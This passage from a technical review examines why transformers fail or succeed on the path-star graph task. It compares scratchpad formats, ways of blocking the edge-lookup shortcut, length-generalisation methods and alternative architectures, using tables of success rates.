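Changes in training can matter as much as model size. In the diffusion study, left-to-right transformers learned the standard path-star task on some graph sizes when they were also trained to predict the edge list, although the number of examples they needed grew rapidly with graph size. Frydenlund trained models to predict only what came after the edge list. Whether training them to predict the edge list too would help with the pairings is an open question.

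Five runs per combination of format and number of arms are too few to rule out occasional success. If a combination had a 45% chance of success per run, all five runs would still fail about one time in twenty. The 60 runs with three or more arms give much stronger evidence when taken together, because if each had even a 5% chance of success, all 60 would also fail only about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that all the combinations are equally difficult, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

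On graphs with two arms, there were too few runs to compare the four scratchpad formats, which succeeded in two, one, none and one of their five runs. There were also too few to show that using a scratchpad helped. Four of the 20 runs with a scratchpad succeeded and none of the five without one did, but if the true success rate were 20% in both cases, all five runs without a scratchpad would fail about a third of the time.

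Graphs with two arms may be a special case, because a single connection determines both pairs, whichever arm the model traces. Xu and colleagues suggest that their small transformers may have used this kind of elimination on such graphs, following one arm and picking the other if the first didn't lead to the target.

Another possibility is that the shortcuts themselves interfered with learning. Frydenlund remarks that the scratchpads introduced new shortcuts that seem to prevent learning, but leaves open whether a learned shortcut does harm or is only a symptom of another problem. These runs can't settle the question, because all four formats let the model find and sort the path ends in the same way.

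### Listing whole arms instead of their ends

Frydenlund predicts that models would learn the task if the scratchpad contained complete arms, but for the wrong reason. For the example, the scratchpad would be 1 8 5 4 9 2 6 3 10, with the arms sorted by leading node. A model could produce it as follows:

1. Find the leading nodes by adjacency and write the lowest, 1.
2. Use edge lookup to get from 1 to 8 and from 8 to 5.
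3. Write the next lowest leading node, 4, and follow its edges to 9 and 2.
4. Do the same for 6, 3 and 10.

To answer the query, the model would find 5 in its scratchpad and copy the arm that ends there. Its accuracy could reach 100% even if the model made no progress on the problem the pairings expose. Frydenlund didn't run this experiment.

The prediction should hold only if each arm is written starting from the node used to sort the arms. If the arms were sorted by target node but still written from the leading node outward, the scratchpad would be 4 9 2 1 8 5 6 3 10. The model would have to start with 4 because that arm ends at the lowest target node, 2. It couldn't determine this from adjacency or edge lookup, so it would again have to guess the first node of each arm.

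Following edges one at a time is a valid way to find a path, and a model that did it reliably would also give the right answer on new graphs. It is a shortcut only if the experiment is meant to test whether the network can connect distant nodes internally. Following edges can be much easier to learn than connecting distant nodes internally. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path back from the target, the models needed only 20 training updates to solve graphs with arms of 21 nodes.

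## Reversed, unordered and sorted scratchpads

The lists of path ends leave out the middle of every arm. Frydenlund also trained models on scratchpads that contain one whole arm, the one the query asks for, and nothing from the others. For the example's query, 7 and 5, there are four formats:

- the arm in reverse: 5 8 1 7
- its nodes in any order, such as 8 7 5 1
- its nodes sorted by number: 1 5 7 8
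- the arm in its normal order: 7 1 8 5

The model writes the usual answer, 7 1 8 5, after the scratchpad, so with the last format it writes the arm twice. All four formats contain the same nodes, but on the largest graphs where Frydenlund tested all four, the reversed format always worked and the others almost never did.

### Which tokens take more than one edge

The reversed format requires at most one edge at each step. The model copies 5 from the query, then uses the pairs 8 5, 1 8 and 7 1 to find 8, 1 and 7. Each edge lookup runs backward, from the second node of a pair to the first. To begin the answer, the model needs the leading node, which is now in the scratchpad just before the 7.

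With the arm in its normal order, the model has to write 1 immediately after 7, which takes two lookups from the target, as in the task without a scratchpad. The model then finds the 8 by edge lookup, and the second time through it can copy everything.

In the unordered format, how hard a token is to predict depends on what the model has already written. For example, finding the 1 takes two lookups if the model starts from the query alone, but one if 8 is already in the scratchpad.

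In the sorted format, no edge joins any two neighbouring tokens of 1 5 7 8, so looking up the previous token does not help. Other sorted arms may have neighbouring tokens joined by an edge by chance, but a list of M nodes in random order has only 2(M − 1)/M such pairs on average, which is below two for any arm length. The model also has to compare numbers to determine which node comes next.

| Scratchpad | Copied from the query | One lookup | Two lookups |
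|---|---|---|---|
| 5 8 1 7 | 5, 7 | 8, 1 | none |
| Any order | 5, 7 | 8, and 1 once 8 is written | 1 before 8 is written |
| 1 5 7 8 | 5, 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 1 8 5 | 5, 7 | 8 | 1 |

With longer arms, the last two rows differ because the sorted format has more tokens that can require several lookups, while the normal order still has only one, the leading node.

### How often each format worked

Frydenlund ran most combinations with five random seeds. The table gives the share of runs in which the model got more than 95% of answers right in free generation.

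| D | M | Reversed | Any order | Sorted | Arm written twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3–5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 7 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 9 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 9 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
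| 5 | 9 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

For two five-node arms written twice, Frydenlund lists 100% of runs as successful but only 80% as clearly above chance, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

The repeated arm is a useful control for the reversed one because it is equally long. If models benefited simply from writing more tokens before the answer, the repeated arm should have helped too. But in these runs, Frydenlund also replaced some scratchpad tokens with random nodes during training, which helps models learn the task even without a scratchpad. With three arms, a version of that replacement alone succeeded in 80% of runs at M=5 and 20% at M=7. Adding the repeated arm gave 100% and 20%, so writing the arm twice seems to contribute little. The extra tokens come too late, because the model has to choose a leading node at the second token.

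The sorted format shows most clearly that the errors come from writing the scratchpad rather than from using it. With four arms, it succeeded in 100%, 60% and 0% of runs at M = 5, 7 and 9. But when Frydenlund supplied the correct scratchpad, all runs at all three lengths passed the 95% mark on the answer. Given the sorted arm 1 5 7 8, a model only has to find the number adjacent to the start node, which is 1, and then follow edges.

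None of the five runs with four nine-node arms succeeded, but all of them beat chance by more than ten percentage points, which Frydenlund takes as a sign that they would have learned the task with more training. With twelve-node arms, 40% of runs succeeded on graphs with two arms and none succeeded on graphs with three or more.

A model can answer correctly even when its scratchpad is wrong. With three arms of nine nodes, only 80% of runs reached 95% accuracy on the sorted list, but all runs reached it on the answer. This is probably because the answer needs only the leading node from the list, so a mistake elsewhere in the list may do no harm.

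### Why models did not find the reversed order

In the unordered format, each training example lists the arm's nodes in a random order. At each step, the model is trained to divide its probability equally among all the arm's nodes that are still missing, rather than to predict only the next node in that order. For the first token of the example, 7, 1, 8 and 5 should each get a probability of 1/4.

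Frydenlund attributes the format's successes to subtask decomposition, which the loss on this first token illustrates. A model that can't do any lookups can still copy 7 and 5 and spread the rest of its probability over the three leading nodes and the three middle nodes of the arms, which gives a loss of 1.94. Learning one lookup, from 5 to 8, lowers the loss to 1.66, and learning the second, from 8 to 1, lowers it to the minimum of 1.39. The standard task has no such intermediate drop in loss, because edge lookup already supplies the 8.

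In free generation, a model trained this way can write the nodes in any order. It could start with 5 and work backward one edge at a time, which would make the task as easy as the reversed format does. Frydenlund concludes that the models didn't learn to do this, because if they had, they would have succeeded on the larger graphs too. This evidence is indirect. Frydenlund did not score the unordered scratchpads that the models generated, so the successful runs could have used any order.

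Frydenlund finds this disappointing because the solution is so obvious to a person. But the training objective discourages that solution. A model that always wrote the arm in reverse would have a higher loss, because it would put all its probability on one node where the objective rewards spreading it equally over several. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether models can discover a good order when training doesn't penalise it.

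Masked diffusion language models offer a partial comparison because they don't have to fill in an answer from left to right. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* reports that standard versions of these models reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms of length five. Only the reversed order gave them a robust training signal, and runs that didn't learn it early could end up guessing forward from the start node. These models can therefore learn the order without being shown it, but whether they do can depend on the random seed.

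### Sorting one arm requires finding it

To write 1 5 7 8, a model has to pick four of the graph's ten numbers, and the edges determine which four. If the 5 and the 2 were swapped in the edge list, the arm ending at 5 would be 7 4 9 5 and the scratchpad would be 4 5 7 9, but the sorted lists of path ends would stay the same.

The sorted format also rewards partial tracing. Suppose the query names 10, so the scratchpad is 3 6 7 10. A model that can't do any lookups but can distinguish leading nodes from middle ones should give 3 a probability of 2/9 as the first token. One lookup, from 10 to 3, shows that 3 is on the arm, and only a leading node of 1 could come before it. The probability rises to 2/3, and a second lookup raises it to 1.

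Frydenlund gives two accounts of the sorted scratchpad that are hard to reconcile as worded. In the main text, Frydenlund calls its performance "harder to explain" because sorting decomposes naturally but ignores the edges once the model has identified the nodes, so it may not help the model learn to trace arms. In an appendix, Frydenlund counts the sorted scratchpad among the methods that decompose the task, because node numbers are random and sorting them therefore puts the arm's nodes in a random order relative to the arm. The same appendix adds that sorting by itself does not decompose the task.

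Separating the choice of nodes from their ordering resolves much of the conflict. Choosing the nodes requires reconstruction and can be learned in stages, while ordering them requires neither reconstruction nor staged learning. With this distinction, the appendix explains why models succeed on small graphs, but not why they fail on larger ones, which puzzles Frydenlund in the main text. Frydenlund suspects that the same limit on graph size affects the paper's other methods, but the cause of that limit is unknown.

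The success rates fit the appendix's explanation fairly well. Assuming five runs for each graph size in the table, 45 of 60 runs succeeded with the unordered format and 46 of 60 with the sorted one. If sorting the nodes numerically made the task much harder or easier, the gap should be larger. The rates don't show whether the failed runs chose the wrong nodes or put the right ones in the wrong order, so sorting could still become a separate problem on long arms.

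### What sorting adds to a node number

In the plain task, node numbers are only labels. The sorted scratchpad gives them an order that holds in every graph. For example, 5 always comes before 7. A model can store this order in its weights, and in that limited sense the numbers acquire a meaning, which Frydenlund calls "node semantics".

Sorting helps training because a sorted arm has only one correct next token, so the model doesn't have to spread its probability over several. It also lets a model improve its guesses without tracing. The first number in a sorted arm is usually low, and the number after 1 5 must be higher than 5. Some of a model's accuracy on a sorted scratchpad can therefore come from general knowledge of numbers.

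The program assigns node numbers at random, so numerical order gives no information about the edges. If it instead numbered the nodes of each arm consecutively from the leading node outward, one arm might run from 2 to 3 to 4 after the start. With arms of the example's length, the leading node would then always be the target minus two, and a model could find it by subtraction, without tracing the arm.

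Frydenlund conjectures that the right kind of meaning would make graph reconstruction much easier, but ran few experiments on it. The conjecture matters for comparisons with pretrained language models, which have already learned meanings from natural language.

### The inductive scratchpad

Frydenlund tested these scratchpads on arms of the same length as in training. A model that writes out one step at a time won't necessarily be able to write more steps than it did in training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed this in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, using graphs that were either one large ring or two separate ones. The model had to predict whether two nodes were on the same ring.

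Without a scratchpad, the task quickly became harder as the rings grew. A model with 10 million weights failed to learn it within 100,000 training steps once the smaller rings had seven nodes. Abbe and colleagues explain this with a measure they call the globality degree. It is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the counts of each token, carry usable information about the answer. The globality degree is at least n for two rings of n nodes, because any n − 1 edges look the same whether they come from one ring or two.

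A scratchpad that follows the ring from one of the two nodes solves this problem. With the edges a→x, x→q and q→a, the model writes a, x, q, a and then 0, because it has returned to a without meeting the other node. This lowers the task's globality degree to three, and models learn the task easily.

Abbe and colleagues then trained a model on 24-node graphs where the scratchpad always took six steps, and tested it on graphs of the same size where it took twelve. The model was perfect on the shorter paths but failed on the longer ones, even though each step was still a single lookup and the input was no longer than before. They think the model had adapted to the number of steps in the training data.

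Their remedy, the inductive scratchpad, makes the model forget all but its latest step. It applies to any task where one rule, used repeatedly, leads to the answer:

s[k] = g(Q, s[k − 1])

Here Q is the question, s[k] is the k-th intermediate result, or state, and g is the rule that the model has to learn. The first state depends only on the question. In the written format, one marker separates the question from the first state, another separates each state from the next, and an end marker closes the sequence. For the small ring above, with a vertical bar as the separator, the states are a | x | q | a, followed by the 0.

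During both training and generation, the model can attend only to the question and the last state when producing the next one. The markers alone wouldn't enforce this. The method also renumbers the token positions so that the last state always comes straight after the question. The twelfth step then has the same layout as the second, and the model can't track how many steps it has taken. Deleting the earlier states during generation has the same effect.

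With this format, the model trained on six steps did generalise to twelve. Abbe and colleagues also tried two tasks without graphs:

- **Parity.** The scratchpad keeps a running parity and updates it one bit at a time. Models trained on up to 30 bits generalised to 50 or 55, depending on the random seed.
- **Addition.** One method puts random spaces between the digits, and models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could add numbers of 18. Another adds random tokens to the input and shifts the operands after each step. It got from 4 digits to 26, but the input looks less natural.

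Besides the restricted memory, these gains depended on random spaces in the parity and addition inputs, which spread short problems over the positions that longer ones will use. Abbe and colleagues also had to supply the states for each task, which requires knowing a suitable rule in advance.

### Length generalisation in later work

Later experiments confirm that position handling matters a great deal. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), models solved parity almost perfectly on inputs of up to 100 bits by combining a scratchpad with position coupling, which gives the same position number to tokens that belong together. With two other ways of handling positions, models with a scratchpad reached only about 35 bits. Without a scratchpad, accuracy fell sharply to chance (50%) on inputs longer than those in training. The set-up differs from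 that of Abbe and colleagues, so the 100 bits and their 50 to 55 are not directly comparable.

*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports a similar dependence. In its parity experiments, models trained on lengths of 10 to 40 were tested on lengths of up to 200, using a scratchpad and a variant of position coupling. Replacing that variant with either of two more common methods made generalisation much worse, even with the scratchpad.

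Huang, Wen and colleagues, in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), study tasks in which a model tracks a state through a series of changes. They prove that the algebraic structure of those changes governs whether step-by-step reasoning learned by gradient descent carries over to longer problems. They also prove that where it doesn't, recursive self-training, in which a model learns from its own solutions, can extend the length it can handle.

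Related evidence comes from images. *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) adapts the globality degree to images by counting patches instead of tokens. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026), recurrent models that saw the whole image in high resolution did well on problems like those in training but worse on longer ones. A model that saw only small areas sharply, with the surroundings blurred, stayed accurate. As with the inductive scratchpad, restricting what the model could use at each step helped it learn a rule it could repeat.

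None of these experiments used path-star graphs. The reversed arm would fit the inductive format easily, with the states 5 | 8 | 1 | 7 and a rule that finds the node before the current one. The ring results make it plausible, but don't establish, that such a model could handle longer arms than it trained on. Searches that branch may be harder. Frydenlund notes that the models of Saparov and colleagues (2025) still failed on larger graphs when given a scratchpad that recorded a depth-first search.

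### Whether a reversed scratchpad is a cheat

Frydenlund thinks that models with a reversed scratchpad solve the task "for the wrong reasons". They only have to look up single edges and copy the result in the opposite order, so they never learn to reconstruct an arm internally.

On the other hand, 5 8 1 7 is the backward solution that the task's designers intended, written out. It works on any path-star graph and, unlike edge lookup in the normal order, uses the target in the query. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) describes reasoning with a scratchpad as a chain of basic skills, each applied to the result of the previous one. By that standard, looking up one edge after another is a proper use of a scratchpad.

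In the standard order, edge lookup depends on a leading node that the model is given in training but can't find on its own. In the reversed order, the model starts from a node in the query, and each lookup produces the token needed for the next, so the model can use the same lookups in free generation as in training.

The designer chooses to start from the target, and the unordered runs suggest that models don't readily make that choice themselves. Abbe and colleagues conjecture more generally that if nobody specifies what a scratchpad should contain, it won't make a task with a high globality degree efficiently learnable. They prove this for one version of the ring task, under technical assumptions.

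The choice also depends on the shape of the graph. *Insertion Language Models* (2025) reports that an ordinary left-to-right model trained to write the path in reverse reaches 100% accuracy on simple star graphs. The paper's harder graphs have arms of unequal length, a start node away from the junction, and edges leading into the junction as well as out of it. A model working backward on such a graph can reach the junction and find several edges leading into it, and a single lookup can't determine which one to follow.

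For path-star graphs, the reversed scratchpad is a legitimate algorithm, but its success is not evidence that the network can connect distant nodes without writing down the steps. Frydenlund's results also don't show that the models learned the backward step as a rule they could repeat indefinitely. The model that Abbe and colleagues trained on six-step paths also took valid single steps, but it failed on twelve-step paths.

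## Whether removing the shortcut makes a model learn the task

A reversed scratchpad avoids the hard step, because each token then takes at most one lookup. Other changes to training let small models find the leading node without a scratchpad, and their success helps decide between two explanations of the original failure.

One view is that edge lookup is the obstacle and training has to block it. For this reason, Bachmann and Nagarajan proposed a model that never receives the correct earlier tokens. Frydenlund argues instead that the model lacks subtask decomposition. It needs practice on shorter versions of the reconstruction, and can then learn the task with edge lookup fully available.

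The explanations are hard to tell apart because blocking the lookup usually creates shorter tasks too. For example, a model that must predict the 8 in 7 1 8 5 without receiving the 1 also practises half of the trace to the leading node. The most informative experiments either block the lookup or add shorter tasks, but not both.

Training a model to output only the leading node removes the edge-lookup shortcut without adding a shorter task. This failed on five-node arms in experiments by Bachmann and Nagarajan and by Frydenlund, so removing the shortcut is not enough. More variety in the data is not enough either. Frydenlund kept the arms at five nodes but varied the number of arms from graph to graph, which left every leading node three lookups away from its target, and none of 15 runs succeeded.

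### Hiding or replacing earlier answer tokens

In one set of experiments, Frydenlund hid some of the answer tokens that the model normally receives during training or replaced them with random nodes from the graph. Both are common ways of adding noise to language model training. The model still predicted one token at a time and generated its test answers in the usual way.

Hiding tokens creates a graded series of tasks. With seven-node arms, the leading node takes five lookups from the target, the node after it takes four, and so on down to one. A model that doesn't receive the correct earlier tokens has to work out these nodes from the target. Replacing tokens adds a further signal. If the model receives 4 in place of 1, edge lookup gives 9, but the correct next token is still 8.

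This method makes the shortcut less useful but does not remove it, because the model can still use edge lookup to predict the token after any visible token. It may also teach the wrong procedure, since the model can fill a gap after a visible node by tracing forward from that node, whereas finding the leading node requires tracing backward. Frydenlund does not establish how much practice in one direction helps with the other.

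Hiding random tokens worked in 17 of 20 runs on graphs with five-node arms but in only 2 of 20 on graphs with nine-node arms. Hiding and replacing whole spans worked better on the longer arms, succeeding in 7 of 10 runs on graphs with two or three nine-node arms.

### Ranking all the remaining nodes

The most successful method keeps the ordinary next-token loss and adds a second one. At each step, the model also has to score all the nodes that are still to come, with nearer ones higher. After the 7 in the example, 1 should score above 8 and 8 above 5, and all three should score above the six nodes on the other arms. For each pair in which node a should outrank node b, the loss adds

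max(0, 1 − (score(a) − score(b)))

This is zero once a leads by at least one point. The example has three such pairs within the arm and 18 between the arm and the rest of the graph. Many of these pairs are much easier to order correctly than the leading node is to predict. For example, one lookup from 5 is enough to put 8 above 9 and 3, and a second puts 1 above 4 and 6. The model still receives every correct earlier token, so it can use edge lookup throughout.

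With this loss, all of Frydenlund's runs succeeded on graphs with two or three arms of twelve nodes. Three of five runs succeeded with four arms, and none succeeded with five, although all five runs on the five-arm graphs beat chance by more than ten percentage points.

The models that succeeded can't have found the leading node by tracing one edge per layer from the target, because on a twelve-node arm that node is ten lookups away and the models had only nine layers. They must have done some of the work in parallel, perhaps by joining segments or by tracing from both ends.

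Two simpler versions did worse. One treats the remaining nodes as an unordered set, and the other gives them fixed weights that decrease with distance. Frydenlund suspects that the weights were so small for distant nodes that those nodes had almost no effect. All three versions go beyond strict next-token prediction, so their results are evidence about decomposition but not about whether next-token prediction is sufficient.

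### Training on trees

Frydenlund also trained models on graphs whose arms branch, then tested them on ordinary path-star graphs. Suppose the example's arm has the edges 7 1, 1 8 and 1 5, so it splits after 1. The model has to finish one branch before starting the next and write the target, 5, last, so the answer is still 7 1 8 5. But two edges now leave 1, and the model has to take the one that does not lead to 5. After 8 there is no edge to follow, so it has to go back to the branch it skipped.

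Each split therefore works like a small two-armed path-star graph inside the larger one. Frydenlund allowed only the part of the arm containing the target to split, and only in two, so that each "split tree" has a single correct order. All 20 runs succeeded on five-node arms, and 12 of 20 succeeded on seven-node arms.

The training data included 10% ordinary path-star graphs along with the trees, because branching shortens the paths and the trees never contain one as long as those in the test. Models trained entirely on path-star graphs never succeeded at these sizes, so training on the trees must have been what allowed these models to succeed.

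Adding shorter tasks does not guarantee success. Trees with up to four branches at a node worked less well, with only nine of 40 runs reaching 95% accuracy, although 37 beat chance by more than ten points. These trees often have several correct next nodes, and training spread the probability equally among them. Frydenlund conjectures, plausibly, that this taught the models to guess evenly, as failing models do at the start node.

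*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a binary tree that branches at every intermediate node, so the previous token never determines the next one. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction begin to learn this task, and models trained to predict several future tokens at once do better still. The paper uses this comparison as a test of learning without the shortcut. However, a path through such a tree also includes choices close to the target, which take only short chains of lookups, so the result fits both explanations. The advantage of multi-token training is harder to explain if edge lookup was the only obstacle.

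### Changing the query or the arm length

Naming a random node of the arm in the query creates shorter tasks without changing the answer. If the query names 8 instead of 5, the model still has to write 7 1 8 5, but the leading node is only one lookup away. It can still find every later node by edge lookup. In Frydenlund's tests, where the query always named the real target, 16 of 20 runs succeeded on five-node arms and 12 of 20 on seven-node arms.

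Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) had tried much the same thing as a baseline in *The Belief State Transformer*, and it failed. Frydenlund argues that it failed because the original data setting makes success rare. In a rerun with a fixed set of one million examples, a pool of 100 node numbers and the query placed after the edges, only three of 20 runs succeeded, so a single seed would probably have failed.

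This may not fully explain the discrepancy. According to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Hu and colleagues generated fresh graphs for every batch. If so, a fixed dataset can't be why their baseline failed. The remaining possible explanations are the other two differences, the training settings, and chance. Frydenlund changed all three features of the data together, so the drop from 16 to three doesn't show which one matters most.

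Training on arms of different lengths has a similar effect to random queries. All 20 runs succeeded with lengths from two to five nodes, but only three of 20 did with lengths up to nine. Adding random-node queries raised that to eight. Both methods provide only one reconstruction task per training example, whereas hidden tokens or a tree can provide several. Frydenlund thinks this may explain why varied lengths and random queries work less well on larger graphs.

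### Listing edges outward from the start

Frydenlund's outward ordering, which mixes the arms but keeps each arm's edges in order from the start, removes the difficulty caused by the causal mask. For the example, the list might be:

```
7 1,  7 6,  1 8,  7 4,  6 3,  4 9,  8 5,  3 10,  9 2
```

The model can attend back to 7 1 when it processes 1 8, and to 1 8 when it processes 8 5, so it can pass the leading node along the arm to the target.

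With this change, 18 of 20 runs succeeded on five-node arms, even though it neither blocks edge lookup nor adds a shorter task. The models still appeared to use edge lookup for the later nodes, because their accuracy on those nodes did not change as they learned the leading node. The mask and the lack of decomposition also seem to be separate problems. On graphs with five arms of nine nodes, three of five runs succeeded with both outward ordering and hidden spans, while none did with hidden spans alone.

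Earlier results make the role of the mask less clear. In 2024, Frydenlund gave the edges to an encoder, which has no causal mask, and the model still failed when the edges were shuffled. That experiment used a fixed dataset, so overfitting could have hidden any benefit of having no mask. But outward ordering may also help by preserving some of the structure of the arms.

The order also gives a little information, because an arm whose first edge comes early in the list is more likely to finish early. With two arms of seven nodes, a model using only this clue would pick the right arm about 62% of the time, assuming the program chooses at random among unfinished arms. This can't produce 95% accuracy, but it is enough to pass Frydenlund's ten-point threshold for beating chance.

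### Why models succeed with edge lookup still available

The table combines Frydenlund's results for two to five arms, assuming five runs for each graph size. Entries with ten runs cover two and three arms, and the entry with five runs covers two. For mixed lengths, M is the length of the longest arm.

| Change to training | Edge lookup | M=5 | M=7 | M=9 | M=12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Available | 0/20 | 0/20 | – | – |
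| Random tokens hidden | Partly blocked | 17/20 | 9/20 | 2/20 | – |
| Spans hidden or replaced | Partly blocked | 17/20 | 10/20 | 7/10 | 1/10 |
| Split trees | Partly blocked | 20/20 | 12/20 | 4/20 | 0/20 |
| Remaining nodes, unordered | Available | 12/20 | 8/20 | 11/20 | 0/20 |
| Remaining nodes, ranked | Available | 19/20 | 17/20 | 18/20 | 13/20 |
| Random node in the query | Available | 16/20 | 12/20 | – | – |
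| Mixed arm lengths | Available | 20/20 | 4/20 | 3/20 | 0/5 |
| Edges listed outward | Available | 18/20 | 8/20 | 2/10 | 0/10 |

Edge lookup works for every node after the leading node, so a successful model does not need to stop using it. Random-node queries replace the training signal lost to the shortcut by making the leading node a target at various distances. Edge lookup can never find that node, so the model can then learn to trace the arm for that one token and use the shortcut for the rest.

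These successes show that a model can learn the task even if training doesn't prevent edge lookup. Frydenlund argues that hiding tokens, too, works through decomposition, since it leaves part of the shortcut in place and other methods succeed while leaving all of it there. Decomposition is a reasonable candidate for what the methods have in common, because they differ in almost every other way.

The stronger claim that decomposition is necessary doesn't hold in every setting. Outward ordering worked without it on small graphs, and Xu and colleagues trained small transformers to find the leading node on four-node arms with that node as the only training target. Frydenlund also acknowledges that the shorter tasks don't seem to need the same procedure as the full one, which makes decomposition hard to define formally. Without a definition, one can easily find some form of decomposition in any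 method that has already worked.

### Three models designed to overcome the failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan's teacherless model predicts all of the answer's tokens at once without seeing any of them, so it can't use edge lookup. They took its successes as evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure. But hiding the whole answer also creates the full series of shorter tasks, so the successes are consistent with both explanations. The model was also unreliable, solving the task in five of 15 reported experiments by Frydenlund's count.

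In *Semformer*, Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024) reran it alongside their own model, which keeps teacher forcing. Semformer inserts four "planning tokens" between the prompt and the answer. During training, a second network compresses the correct answer into a few vectors, and the language model learns to predict those vectors at the planning tokens before it generates the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Large on six of their eight graph sizes.

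| D | M | Standard training | Teacherless | Unordered answer nodes | Semformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 1.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 20.1 | 97.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 30 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 99.2 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 99.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

When the teacherless model fails, it does worse than a model that guesses an arm and follows it by edge lookup. Edge lookup requires earlier tokens, which the teacherless model does not have.

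Yin and colleagues claim that Semformer mitigates the shortcut by making the model predict a representation of the answer in advance. Their controls suggest that this prediction matters, since adding planning tokens without it left accuracy at chance. The extra computation alone therefore didn't help. Semformer could still use edge lookup, which is evidence that training doesn't have to block it.

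With GPT-2 Large, predicting the answer's nodes as an unordered set worked nearly as well as Semformer. With the smaller GPT-2, it dropped to chance on two of the eight graph sizes, while Semformer stayed at 98% or above on all of them. Predicting only the next three tokens worked on one size, 20 arms of five nodes, and only with the larger model. On a 20-node arm, three tokens from the start is still far from the target, so this method gives the model no short backward chains to start from.

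Semformer has limits too. After training on graphs with 20 arms of ten nodes, it scored 60.2% with 21 arms and 2.8% with 25. On graphs with ten arms of 40 nodes, it stayed at chance.

The belief state transformer of Hu and colleagues has one encoder that reads the beginning of a sequence and another that reads the end. From each pair of beginning and end, it predicts the next token after the beginning and the last token before the end. At test time, the second encoder receives an empty sequence. The model solved all three graph sizes they tried, including graphs with two arms of 20 nodes. Its accuracy fell to chance when either the second encoder or the backward prediction was removed.

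Hu and colleagues argue that the additional predictions keep training from becoming a problem as hard as parity. They also prove that, in the ideal case, their training objective produces a belief state, an internal summary containing everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. They show that next-token and multi-token training don't guarantee one.

Decomposition can also explain their result. The leading node is one lookup away when the second encoder has read 8 5, and two lookups away when it has read only 5. The result also depends on the supply of data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses the original 200,000 fixed examples and attributes the belief state transformer's weaker performance in that setting to the lack of fresh graphs.

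Frydenlund's experiments show that small graphs don't require a new architecture, but not that ordinary next-token training can match these models on arms of 20 or 30 nodes. The comparison is also uneven because Semformer started from pretrained networks far larger than Frydenlund's.

### When the model has memorised the graph

In all the experiments described so far, the model receives a new graph in each prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, which Nagarajan co-wrote, instead uses one large path-star graph that the model has to memorise. In some training examples, the model receives a node and must output a neighbour, and together these examples cover every edge. In others, it receives a target node and must output the path to it from the start node. The test uses targets whose full paths never appeared in training.

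A model that has memorized a graph's edges can predict each later node on a path by looking up the edge from the node before it. Ordinary next-token training succeeds despite this shortcut, on graphs with tens of thousands of nodes and paths of six to ten steps. Training on the leading node alone, which removes the shortcut, also reaches up to 100% accuracy on unseen paths, even though the model gets no intermediate path-finding tasks.

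According to the paper, memorising the edges changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent the nodes. Nodes on the same arm end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear together in a training example. The model can then find the leading node with a single comparison instead of a chain of up to ten lookups, by picking the neighbour of the start whose vector is most similar to the target's.

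Several experiments support this. When the researchers froze the embeddings at their initial values, models failed to learn the chain. The similarity within arms appeared even when the models trained only on single edges, and training them further on leading nodes alone then gave high accuracy on unseen paths. On large graphs, the models needed to memorise each edge in both directions.

A model can't do this in the usual task, because a node number belongs to a different arm in each new graph and a fixed vector can't encode which one. The result is therefore consistent with the original failure, but it shows that a model can learn to find paths despite teacher forcing and edge lookup when the nodes keep their identity. It also fits Frydenlund's conjecture that meaningful nodes would make reconstruction easier. It is still unclear why models organise their memory this way, since the paper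 finds that a plain table of edges would fit the data equally well and is easier to learn.

### Larger graphs and the missing explanation

Every method Frydenlund tried eventually failed as graphs grew. Some runs may have failed only because they needed more training. For example, the ranking runs with five arms of twelve nodes all beat chance. Limited depth could also matter on long arms, since an eight-layer model can't trace ten edges at one edge per layer. But limited depth can't explain why success often becomes rarer with more arms, since adding arms doesn't make each arm longer. Frydenlund suspects that different problems limit scaling in arm length and in the number of arms.

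More varied graphs don't remove the limit. Saparov and colleagues used graphs with a balanced mix of path lengths, which automatically include shorter tasks. Frydenlund reports that fewer than 20% of the Saparov group's runs succeeded on graphs with more than 40 nodes.

Frydenlund also admits that the experiments don't explain why models need decomposition. Bachmann and Nagarajan's search argument suggests one answer. If a model had ten candidate routines per step and got feedback on each of the thirteen lookups on a 15-node arm, it would have to try at most 130 routines instead of 10¹³ chains. The study of memorised graphs uses similar reasoning to explain why long chains should be hard to learn.

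That argument predicts that difficulty grows steeply with each lookup, but it doesn't predict where learning should stop. It therefore doesn't explain why Xu and colleagues' small transformers learned no more than two lookups, while Frydenlund's models, with edges listed outward, learned three in most runs without intermediate feedback.

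## Guessing from degree whether two nodes are connected

In a path-star graph, a model can use degree to identify the ends of arms, but not to work out which ends belong together. In the yes/no task of deciding whether a path joins two nodes, degree alone can give most of the right answers. Researchers usually generate the graphs for this task by placing edges at random, so a node's degree is a good clue to how much of the graph it can reach.

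### Why degree predicts a connection

Take six nodes and four directed edges, where a path can only go from the first node of a pair to the second:

```
1 4,  4 2,  2 5,  3 6
```

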